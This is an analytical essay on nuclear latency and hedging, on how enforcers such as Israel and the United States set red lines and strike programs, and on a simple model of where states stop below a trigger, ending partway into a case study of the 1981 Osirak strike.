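# How states keep nuclear programs below the level that provokes attack, and whether AI developers would do the same under an enforcer

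## Nuclear latency, hedging and the powers that enforce limits

Nuclear latency is a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons, whether or not its government wants any. Every country with a nuclear power industry has some. A few governments have gone well beyond what their industry needs, assembled most of what a bomb requires, and stopped short of building one. Rivals and allies have responded with inspections, sanctions, sabotage and air strikes. An enforcer is a state or international body that can detect a program that goes too far and punish or stop it. The trigger is the level or act at which the enforcer actually intervenes, and a red line is a trigger that the enforcer has announced. This history bears on artificial intelligence because some proposals would put AI developers under an enforcer, and developers might then build to just below its limit.

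In early 2013, Iran reportedly slowed its approach to an Israeli limit on enriched uranium while keeping its enrichment plants running. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told the United Nations in September 2012 that Israel would not let Iran acquire enough material for a bomb. Israeli officials privately put the limit at 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, and Iran was adding 14 or 15 kilograms a month. Diplomats in Vienna then reported that Iran had resumed converting small amounts of this uranium into reactor fuel, which is much harder to use for weapons. "We will all be doing the mathematics soon," one diplomat said in a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

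### Two routes to the material for a bomb

The core of a nuclear weapon is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either is usually the bottleneck in a first weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, assumes that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a first-generation bomb.

The uranium route starts with natural uranium, which is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction on its own. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by weight. The physicist John Holdren describes the usual method in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Operators feed a uranium gas into centrifuges that spin at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules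 move outward, and the gas near the axis comes out very slightly richer in uranium-235, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in a chain.

The plutonium route requires a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A separate reprocessing plant must then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive. Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. A state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant can therefore make plutonium but cannot use it in a weapon. Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann (2013), in *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran*, cited estimates that Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak could yield about 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, but Iran had no facility to separate it.

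### Why enrichment percentages mislead

Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and weapon designers prefer about 93 percent. Going from 5 to 93 percent takes relatively little additional work, because enrichment means removing uranium-238 and most of that removal happens at the start.

Holdren calculates the kilograms of feed required for each kilogram of product as (*x* product − *x* waste) / (*x* feed − *x* waste), where *x* is the share of uranium-235 in each material. With waste at 0.3 percent, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium. Enriching those 232 kilograms to 5 percent leaves just under 20 kilograms to enrich further.

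Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing one kilogram of uranium at 93 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 202 units. About 144 of those go into reaching 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, so a state that has made that fuel has already done 71 percent of the work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, says that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work.

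| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 93% | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 232 | None |
| 5% | Fuel for power reactors | 19.7 | 71% |
| 20% | Fuel for research reactors | 4.7 | About 90% |
| 60% | Almost no civilian use | 1.55 | 97% |
| 93% | Weapons | 1 | 100% |

A program that halts at 60 percent has thus done nearly all the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, and it may not need to go further to build a bomb. Holdren cites unclassified calculations showing that a simple implosion bomb made with 60 percent enriched uranium would explode with about a quarter of the force of one made with the same mass of 93 percent enriched uranium.

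By the same arithmetic, a civil program confers latency even when the state has no ill intent. Enriching the fuel for one large power reactor takes roughly 146,000 units of separative work a year. A crude bomb needs about 10,000, and a more efficient design needs half that. A plant that can supply one reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

### Capacity and intention

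In the 1960s forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite asked why they never appeared. Part of the answer was nuclear hedging, Levite's term for keeping "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons", or at least appearing to keep one. The option had to rest on the country's own technical capacity, and "relatively rapid" could mean anything from several weeks to a few years.

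Bowen and Moran (2015), in *Living with nuclear hedging*, describe hedging as "nuclear latency with intent". They propose judging intent by how well a program fits its stated civil purpose, how leaders talk about it at home, and how diplomats defend it abroad. In April 2015, Iran had some 19,000 centrifuges, although Russia was supplying the fuel for its only power reactor. That mismatch is evidence of intent, which the centrifuges alone would not be.

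Hedgers also differ in what would make them go further. The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts them into three types by their circumstances, as described in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of his book. A technical hedger faces no acute threat but keeps the technology available, and its attitude to the bomb is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". An insurance hedger is threatened but has a great power's formal guarantee. It will build a bomb if something specific happens, above all if the guarantor abandons it, and Japan is the standard example. A hard hedger is threatened and has no such guarantee, and its politicians cannot agree on building a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026) places Iran in this group.

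Once the politicians do agree, the state is no longer hedging, and Narang expects most future states in that position to conceal a weapons program. A government that hides its work is trying to escape the enforcer's notice rather than stopping at a level the enforcer would tolerate.

A threshold state is one that could build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to. Brewer notes that no agreed definition exists, but Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, suggest three to six months. They also make intention part of the test and reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate unintentionally, whereas Brewer uses the word for capability of any origin. The definition affects which states qualify. Japan, for example, could probably build a weapon within months, which puts it at the threshold on capability alone. If intention also counts, its status is unclear, because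 Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that it has active plans for a weapons option.

### Breakout time and the time to a weapon

Breakout time is the time a state would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb itself, though officials and journalists often treat it as if it did. Engineers must still turn the uranium gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, and build the explosives and electronics that set it off. Holdren reports that respectable estimates of how long these steps, known as weaponization, would take Iran run from a month to a year. A missile warhead takes longer. In 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, estimated that Iran would need about a year to build a bomb and another one or two years to fit it to a delivery vehicle.

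One also cannot simply add the periods together. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, from Iran Watch, points out that a state could make the other components while it enriches, in laboratories small enough to escape detection. The timeline also assumes that the state races openly at known sites. A state that chose to "sneak out" through hidden facilities would probably take longer, but its rivals might not know that it had begun.

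Analysts rely on breakout time anyway because inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges but have no comparable way to measure progress on a warhead. If producing the material is the last step an outsider can reliably see, an enforcer has good reason to set its threshold for acting there, well before a weapon exists.

### What the treaty permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

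The treaty does not define "manufacture". It sets no ceiling on enrichment, as The New York Times observed in *Iran's High Card at the Nuclear Negotiation Table* (2012), and no limit on how much enriched uranium or separated plutonium a member may hold. It does not forbid casting uranium metal, though doing so has few peaceful uses. A member may withdraw on ninety days' notice if it judges that its security requires withdrawal.

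These gaps were deliberate. Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators knew many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to build one later. The bargain rested partly on the belief that bomb material was hard to make, and harder to make in secret. Centrifuges have since weakened that belief, because a centrifuge plant can be far easier to hide than the negotiators imagined.

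So a state can hedge lawfully if it declares its nuclear material and admits inspectors. But a hidden enrichment plant breaks the safeguards agreement even if nobody there is designing a weapon. The UN Security Council can also demand that a particular state stop doing what the treaty allows, as it did with Iran, whose government rejected the demands as illegitimate. At some point, a collection of parts also becomes a weapon. Levite and Dalton place a state that is hours or days from assembly beyond the threshold, though no legal text sets it there.

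### Who enforces, and with what

The IAEA detects more than it enforces. Its inspectors check whether a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete, and they depend on that state for access. They have no routine mandate to investigate warhead design or missiles. When the agency finds a problem, it reports to its board of governors, which can refer the matter to the Security Council. Levite and Dalton note that, as an awkward side effect, a state can use the inspectors' reports to certify how far it has advanced and to show that it did so within the rules.

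The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. According to Bowen and Moran, Chinese and Russian support for Iran weakened this tool. The United States also imposes its own sanctions, which don't need the Council's approval.

Pressure from an ally can be stronger than either. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw its protection from South Korea if it continued its nuclear weapons program. Pressure has worked less well on states with no such protection to lose. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. South Africa went on to build a handful of weapons in secret.

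Sabotage is less of a burden on the enforcer than war and is easier to deny. By 2013 assassins had killed several Iranian scientists, and observers widely assumed the killings were part of a covert campaign against the nuclear program.

The last resort is the preventive strike, which is meant to stop a state from developing a capability rather than to head off an imminent attack. Israel has made this a policy. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government declared that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. Later Israeli governments acted on this Begin doctrine against Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. The doctrine is more a statement of purpose than a red line, because it leaves open how far a hostile program may go before Israel strikes.

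That point has tended to come late. Levite, a former senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission, and Dalton argue that Israeli leaders put off the decision in all three cases. They find the same reluctance among governments generally. A strike may only delay a program, and it may persuade the target to build the bomb. Leaders therefore tend to reject using force to keep a state from reaching the threshold, but hold it in reserve against a state about to cross it. A hedging government that knows this may reasonably conclude that it has room to advance, but it may misjudge how much.

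### Stopping at a line, or because of it

A nuclear program that stops below a trigger may have stopped for other reasons. Observers disagreed at the time about how to interpret Iran's fuel conversions. American, European and Israeli officials told the Wall Street Journal's Jay Solomon that Iran's supreme leader had decided to stay within Israel's limit for the time being (*Iran Cools Nuclear Work as Vote Looms*, 2013). A few months earlier, one envoy had attributed a pause in the conversions to "a technical issue" in making fuel (*Why is Iran's nuclear stockpile growing?*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2012).

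Other states have stopped for other reasons. They may value an ally's protection more than a bomb, find the last steps too expensive, or have voters who strongly oppose the idea. Some governments never wanted a weapon. Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence analysts and scholars have repeatedly attributed weapons ambitions to programs that had little or none. Before concluding that the trigger stopped a program, we would want evidence that the leaders knew roughly where it was, changed course when it appeared or moved, and would otherwise have continued.

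## When it pays to stop short of a trigger

How close a state can safely come to a trigger depends largely on how accurately the enforcer can measure its program. A state can stop just below the trigger if the enforcer sees everything, but it should stop much lower if the enforcer has only rough estimates, and in that case it would sometimes do better to race for a bomb.

### A simple model

The numbers in this illustrative model are arbitrary. Suppose a state can raise its nuclear capability from 0 to 10 and gains 1 unit of benefit from each step. The enforcer strikes if its estimate of the state's capability exceeds 8. A strike reduces the state's benefit by 20 units.

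With perfect observation, the state should stop just under 8, where it collects almost 8 units at no risk. If many states faced the same enforcer, most would stop just below the trigger. This is clustering, meaning more programs stop just below a trigger than would without it.

Now suppose the enforcer's estimate contains a random error that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. A state that stopped at 7.9 would face a 46 percent chance of a strike, and on average it would lose more than it gained. It should retreat until one more step would add exactly as much expected punishment as benefit. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, that point is:

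*x* = 8 − σ√(2 ln(20 / (σ√(2π))))

| Standard deviation of the error | Best place to stop | Chance of a strike there | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 8 | 0 | Just under 8 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 0.9% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.1% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.8% | 3.7 |

Doubling the punishment changes the best stopping point less here than halving the error does. With an error of 1, doubling the loss from a strike to 40 lowers the best stopping point only from 6.0 to 5.6. Halving the error instead raises it to 6.8.

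The state can also be wrong about where the line is. If its guess has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the enforcer's, the combined standard deviation is about 1.4 and the best stopping point falls to 5.4. States will therefore cluster tightly only if both they and the enforcer measure accurately. Otherwise the threat may still restrain them, but they will stop at scattered points well below the line, and an outsider may see no connection between those points and the line.

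A state can also ignore the line and dash for a bomb. Let *B* be the extra prize for finishing, since a nuclear-armed state is much harder to attack, and let *q* be the chance of a strike on the way. The dash is then worth 10 + *B* − 20*q*. With an error of 1, stopping is worth about 5.5, so the dash is better than stopping only if 10 + *B* − 20*q* exceeds 5.5. The chance of a strike must therefore be below about 22 percent if *B* is 0, or about 72 percent if *B* is 10.

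That formula favors a dash for the bomb because it assumes the state can finish its bomb even after a strike. If a strike also wiped out everything the state had gained, a state with a prize of 10 should accept at most a 36 percent chance of being struck.

Poor measurement by the enforcer makes a cautious state stop lower, but it also makes stopping less rewarding and a dash more tempting. With a prize of 10 and the original formula, a state facing a perfectly informed enforcer should dash if the chance of a strike is below 60 percent. If the enforcer's error is 2, that threshold rises to 81 percent.

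### Choosing what to forbid

In the model, the enforcer watches a single number, but a real enforcer must decide what to measure, and a determined government will look for gaps in that measure. Political scientists distinguish four weaknesses in red lines: they can be arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

An arbitrary line doesn't mark a natural break. A stock of 241 kilograms of enriched uranium is hardly more dangerous than one of 239, so a government can creep past a limit of 240 in steps too small to justify a war. A line at a first nuclear test is much harder to creep past, because a government has either conducted a test or it hasn't.

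When a line is imprecise, the target can pick the interpretation it likes. In the 1960s Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials in 1968 that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced.

If the enforcer can't verify compliance with a line, as with a ban on designing warheads, the target can cross it in secret. It can also get around a line that blocks only one route to the bomb. If the enforcer forbids only plutonium reprocessing, for example, a government can enrich uranium instead.

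It is hard to avoid all four at once and still act in time. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) reviews the main candidate triggers for Iran. A nuclear test would be public and nearly impossible to misread, but before testing one device, Iran could produce enough uranium for several bombs and hide it in different places. The enforcer would then have more targets to find and more to fear from a failed attack.

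A line at one bomb's worth of material comes earlier, and Netanyahu chose a version of it in 2012. Lebovic objects that this line is incomplete, because a growing stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent is no more dangerous than a growing number of centrifuges that produce reactor-grade uranium, which could eventually supply a whole arsenal.

The enforcer could act earlier still, when a state does something that casts doubt on its peaceful intentions, such as leaving the NPT. The state's facilities may be easy to destroy at that point, but the evidence that it wants a weapon is at its weakest, and it might have left for some other reason.

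Enforcers with different weapons will also prefer different triggers. Israel lacked the American air force's ability to refuel large formations and penetrate deep bunkers, so it wanted to act while Iranian sites were still within its reach. The United States could wait longer. A government that faces both enforcers must track two triggers, and the weaker enforcer may have the lower one.

Eric Brewer and Nicholas Miller have argued for a red line at 90 percent enrichment. Inspectors can measure enrichment accurately if they have access, and 90 percent is already understood to mean weapons grade, so the line is clear and not entirely arbitrary. The main objection is that it encourages governments to enrich as far as they can without crossing it. A state that stops at 60 percent has respected the line, though it has done nearly all the enrichment work for a bomb.

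Lebovic likewise objects to announced lines in general because the target learns that it can "snuggle up to the line". The enforcer may also find itself fighting mainly to protect its credibility. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria's government against using chemical weapons, without specifying how much use or what proof would bring a response. When he later conceded that the government might have used them and did not respond forcefully, critics said he had damaged American credibility well beyond Syria.

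In the model, neither announcing the line nor keeping it vague is clearly better for the enforcer. Announcing it removes the state's error of 1 and raises the state's best stopping point from 5.4 to 6.0, which lets the state build more capability. But vagueness lowers the value of stopping from 5.5 to 4.7, so a state is more likely to dash if the prize is large enough.

Lebovic's more basic complaint is that measurable lines distract policymakers from intentions. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear infrastructure than Iran, yet Iran attracts the attention. He finds the same habit in the Cold War, when American hawks and doves argued over missile counts and treaty loopholes but really disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. Hawks stopped worrying about a Soviet attack once Moscow accepted on-site inspections and agreed to cut its missiles, even though the structure of the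 Soviet nuclear force had not changed much.

This is a fair criticism of the model too. Its enforcer reacts only to capability, whereas real enforcers tolerate far more from a government they trust. A state can therefore stay below a trigger by changing what others believe about its intentions, as well as by hiding or slowing its work. But intentions are difficult to observe and can change quickly. A government can't easily check whether it is complying with a rule against looking hostile, so if both sides want a limit they can monitor, they will probably base it on amounts of nuclear material and numbers of centrifuges.

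### What latency is worth

The model also assumes that every step toward a bomb is worth the same to the state. Scholars disagree about how much latency is worth and whether more of it is better.

Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes three ways a government without a bomb might use its capacity to build one to deter others. In the mildest, which he calls deterrence by proliferation, the government threatens to arm if a rival does something it wants to prevent. In 1974 the Shah of Iran boasted that his country would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought. The American ambassador, Richard Helms, took this as a warning that Iran would not stand by if Israel or Egypt acquired nuclear weapons.

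Deterrence by delayed attack relies on the prospect that a government would build a bomb after a war began and then use it. Fuhrmann cites Japan as an example. In 1999, American military intelligence judged that Japan could produce a crude device within a year. China or North Korea might hesitate to start a long war with such a country.

Deterrence by doubt depends on rivals suspecting that a state already has the bomb. Before the 1991 ground war against Iraq, the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. The coalition attacked despite that worry, and Iraq had no such device.

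With all these threats, unlike ordinary nuclear threats, the punishment usually comes late. An attacker may expect to win the war or destroy the nuclear sites before the bomb is ready. A leader may give little weight to harm that will fall on a successor, or may not think that far ahead. Arming is also expensive and invites sanctions, so a threat to do it over a minor dispute sounds like a bluff. And the program itself may give a rival a reason to attack.

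Fuhrmann argues that a state can reduce these problems if it meets three conditions. It should have a known ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, which shortens the delay. The stakes should be high enough that others would believe it might arm. And it should show restraint, for instance by accepting inspections and avoiding work useful only for weapons. Restraint matters because a rival that expects the state to build a bomb whatever happens has nothing to gain by holding back.

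However, the more convincingly a government shows that it has no bomb, the less it can exploit doubt about whether it has one. Even a state that meets the conditions should expect benefits that are, in Fuhrmann's words, "small and inconsistently obtained".

Enrichment and reprocessing also affect how easily an enforcer can destroy a program. A young program may depend on a single reactor. A state with working enrichment plants usually has more sites, can move or hide some of its equipment, and has people who know how to rebuild. Bombing an operating facility may also spread radioactive material. So the danger of attack may peak while a program is alarming but still easy to destroy, rather than rising steadily with capability as it does in the model. That would give the enforcer a reason to strike early and the state a reason to hurry through that stage.

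Tristan Volpe is more doubtful about the value of getting close to a bomb. He studies compellence, the use of threats to make another government do something, whereas deterrence aims to stop it from acting. In *Threatening Proliferation* (2018), he notes that American allies had tried compellence by 1975. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had sought more military support from Washington, and Japan had bargained for the return of Okinawa. Each implied that it would stay non-nuclear if the United States agreed, but might not otherwise.

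Such a bargain needs both a believable threat and a believable promise. A state with little nuclear technology can't make a believable threat. As its technology advances, the threat becomes easier to believe, but the promise becomes harder to believe. Volpe concludes that a state's position is strongest when it first becomes able to produce fissile material, and that further progress brings diminishing returns. In a later book, *Leveraging Latency*, which includes case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, he calls this point the sweet spot.

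If Volpe is right, a state that wants concessions has a reason to stop soon after it learns to make fissile material, even if nobody would attack it for continuing. An enforcer's red line may lie close to the same point, so states might cluster just below the line for reasons unrelated to it.

Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, disagrees with Volpe about how close to a bomb a state should be. He thinks closer is better for deterrence, because a short path to the bomb leaves an attacker less time to escape punishment. But he accepts that a state must also reassure others. The two positions are partly compatible, because a government trying to prevent an invasion does not need to offer a rival much beyond peace, while a government demanding concessions must persuade the other side that making them will bring restraint.

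Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark doubt that states gain much from nuclear latency, however close they are to a weapon. They conclude that latency does not generally substitute for an arsenal and, in a passage that Fuhrmann quotes, that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* adds a case that is hard to square with optimism about latency. Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions from 2023 to 2025, but Israel and the United States still struck it.

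Fuhrmann could reply that the theory's condition about restraint was not met. Two months before the strikes of June 2025, he had written that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on building a bomb, and that this belief weakened Iran's deterrent. But if restraint depends on what the rival believes, and we infer that belief from the attack, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Testing it would require establishing what the attackers believed from evidence gathered before they decided to attack.

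Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan especially well placed. All three can make fissile material, and few observers suspect them of running a weapons program. They are also U.S. allies, so their experience may be a poor guide to what the same technology would do for a state Washington regards as an enemy.

Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation 'Danger Zone'*, proposes that states are most likely to go on to build nuclear weapons when they are at a middle level of nuclear development. States below that level probably can't build a bomb, and states that have passed through it without building one are unlikely to do so later. The "danger zone" in his title refers to the risk of proliferation, so a state inside it is not necessarily in danger of attack.

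If the pattern holds, an enforcer that treats every technical advance as an increase in danger will worry too much about mature civil programs. But a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that governments that never wanted a bomb are the most likely to pass through the middle stages of development without building one. In that case, we could learn little from their restraint about a government that wanted a bomb and stopped only because it feared attack.

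### Why a promise to stop may not be enough

A state that decides to stop still needs the enforcer to believe that it has stopped, and it must trust the enforcer not to attack anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat to shoot after one more step works only if it carries a promise not to shoot someone who stops. In the model, if the state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the enforcer will strike whatever it does, the value of stopping falls from 5.5 to about 1.6, and much riskier alternatives start to look reasonable.

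An enforcer can do better by attacking than by waiting if it expects the other state to build a bomb. Suppose two governments divide something worth 100 units a year according to their military strength. The enforcer now gets 70 units a year, but its share will fall to 40 if the other state builds a bomb. If the enforcer fights now, it will lose 100 units once but keep its 70 a year for good. Over ten years, it would get 600 units by fighting and 400 by waiting while the other state builds the bomb.

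To prevent this war, the weaker state could offer the enforcer the entire 100 for the first year, but that would raise the enforcer's ten-year total only to 460. It could also promise to keep taking a small share after it has the bomb, but once armed it could demand more, and nobody could force it to honor the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would be better off with a lasting bargain, but they fight because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break it.

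A promise to stop below the trigger has the same problem if the state keeps its plants. The state may have sincere reasons for stopping now that no longer hold in five years. It can make the promise more credible by giving up equipment or accepting inspectors who would notice if it changed course, but both steps reduce the latency that made stopping attractive.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that building a bomb is a choice, unlike the economic growth that gradually makes some countries stronger. If the enforcer could always detect a state building a bomb and would certainly respond with war, the state would have no reason to build one, and the threat alone would keep the peace. War becomes possible when the state might arm in secret and present the enforcer with a finished bomb.

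The enforcer must then decide on ambiguous evidence. Suppose a strike would do it 30 units of harm and a hostile bomb would do it 90. It should strike if it thinks the chance that a state has a secret program that will succeed is greater than one in three. At exactly that level of suspicion, two out of three strikes would hit states that were not building a bomb.

The state would want to arm if it knew the enforcer would never strike on such evidence, but the enforcer would have no reason to strike if it knew the state would never arm. In the models, neither course is stable, so the state sometimes arms and the enforcer sometimes attacks. A state that has stopped can therefore still be attacked, because the enforcer can't be sure that it has.

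Debs and Monteiro conclude from this that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. A powerful enforcer loses less by striking, so it can act on weaker evidence. In the example above, if the enforcer lost only 9 units by striking instead of 30, a 10 percent suspicion would be enough to justify a strike, and nine in ten strikes at that level of suspicion would be mistakes.

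Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. US intelligence agencies had judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Later reviews, as Lebovic recounts, found that the agencies had been unable to set aside the belief that Iraq still had illicit weapons and the means to produce them. The case fits the idea that uncertainty can lead to a mistaken war. But American officials may not have been making the careful calculation the model describes, because some were already convinced and so lowered the standard of proof.

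*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, models a state that can invest in a weapons program over time while its opponent gets only imperfect information about the state's efforts and progress. The opponent keeps revising its estimate of how close the program is to a bomb. It can wait while success looks distant, but war becomes more attractive once it believes that the bomb is near and that further delay may leave it facing an armed rival.

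An enforcer unsure of a program's progress may overestimate it and attack when the state is years from a bomb or has stopped trying to build one. It may also underestimate the program and fail to act before the state has a bomb. Because the trigger is what the enforcer's leaders believe, a defector's story or a new intelligence estimate may prompt an attack even if the state has not installed another centrifuge.

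In data compiled by Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps, governments seriously considered preventive attacks on nuclear facilities in 18 cases between 1942 and 2000. The count shows that the danger was real, but it doesn't give the chance of a strike on a state near the threshold, because governments can seriously consider an attack and be far from launching one.

### Could statistics reveal clustering?

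Economists have a well-developed way to detect clustering around tax thresholds. For example, if a tax rate jumps at an income of $50,000, researchers count taxpayers in narrow income bands and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near the threshold. From the curve, they estimate how many people would report incomes near $50,000 if the rate did not change there, then compare that estimate with the actual count.

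If the curve predicts 2,000 people in the band just below the threshold and the tax records show 2,600, the excess is 600. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 45, so the excess is far too large to be chance. A shortage just above the threshold would strengthen the case, since it would suggest that the extra people came from there. The case would be stronger still if the government raised the threshold and the cluster moved with it.

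There are far too few nuclear programs for this. Fuhrmann counts thirteen countries that reached partial latency, meaning laboratory-scale production of fissile material, according to a review of his book that the Peace Research Institute Oslo published. Ten reached full latency, with plants able to make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons.

That makes 33 countries over some eight decades. If each were equally likely to fall in any of the model's ten steps, we would expect about three per step. Chance alone would put six or more in a given step just below a trigger about 12 percent of the time. An analyst who chose the step after looking at the data could find a cluster that large much more often.

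Even with more cases, nuclear programs would be harder to compare than taxpayers, who face the same published threshold and report their incomes in dollars. Nuclear programs face different enforcers, whose triggers are often secret and sometimes change. It isn't obvious how to measure a stock of plutonium, a centrifuge plant and a half-finished warhead design on one scale. The count would also miss any program that nobody discovered.

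The distribution would not be smooth even if all the triggers disappeared, because civil programs stop at the enrichment levels that reactors use. For example, the United States asked Pakistan to stay at 5 percent, where a purely civil program might have stopped anyway. Countries grouped just below such a line could therefore be hedgers complying with the limit or ordinary reactor operators.

The absence of a cluster just below the trigger would be equally hard to interpret. A state that fears an enforcer with poor intelligence may stop at 4.7 when the trigger is at 8, too far below to be part of a cluster. The histories of individual programs are better evidence.

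## Iraq and the bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had accounted for all of the reactor's fuel. Iraq responded by starting a larger program in secret.

### What France and Italy sold

Iraq signed the NPT in 1969 but began considering nuclear weapons as early as 1971, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Around the end of 1974, it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor that sat in a pool of ordinary water, along with a much smaller companion. The French called the large reactor Osirak, and the Iraqis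 called it Tammuz. Italy supplied laboratories with hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians could extract plutonium from irradiated uranium.

In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon, though he added that this was not its declared purpose.

Iraq could get material for a bomb from the reactor in two ways. It could take the fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93 percent, or place natural uranium in and around the core to make plutonium.

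Neither route to a bomb would have worked by the time Israel struck. France had delivered about 12.5 kilograms of fuel, half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb, and the reactor was idle, so it was making no plutonium. Hans Gruemm, who oversaw the agency's inspections, described them in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981). Inspectors measured the fuel when it arrived in June 1980 and found it all there in January 1981. They planned only two or three visits a year while the stock was so small, and one every two weeks once it passed the amount needed for a bomb. The agency also intended to install cameras, and French technicians were to stay for several years.

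Experts disagreed about how much plutonium the reactor could make. The estimates below come from Reiter. For each estimate, the last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 8 kilograms, the IAEA's figure for one bomb.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Years to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 |
| France | 4 kg | 2 |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 |
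| CIA, if Iraq surrounded the core with uranium | Up to 10 kg | Less than 1 |

Gruemm thought the best arrangement could produce one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year. But Iraq would have needed several full loads of French fuel each year and changes to the reactor that anyone looking into the pool could see. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would also have had to move radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. If they noticed, France could stop supplying fuel. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), CIA analysts also doubted that Iraq could surround the core with uranium undetected.

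France also took precautions. In the late 1970s it tried to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent. Iraq refused, and France sent the original fuel, largely because Caramel was not yet on the market. French officials also told Washington about secret measures to make the fuel harder to misuse. One was to irradiate it before delivery, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of an introduction to declassified American records. It is unclear whether France told Israel about these measures.

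### Sabotage, diplomacy and the strike

In April 1979, Israeli agents bombed the reactor core at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, where it was awaiting shipment (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025). The attack damaged but did not destroy the core, and France and Iraq continued the project. Israeli agents may also have killed three engineers who worked for Iraq's program, an Egyptian in Paris and two Iraqis.

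Meanwhile, on July 17, 1980, Begin urged the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to have Washington do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a secret cable sent two days after the attack, Lewis (1981) reminded his superiors of his July 1980 warning that Israel might act within six months, possibly from the air, unless France changed its policy. Lewis also recalled that when he brought Begin a reassuring reply from Washington in August, Begin answered that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

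On September 30, early in the Iran-Iraq war, two Iranian jets attacked the site. They did little damage, but the French and Italian technicians left for several months. Lewis believed that Israel had been about to strike the site itself and called off the raid because the technicians' departure stopped the work.

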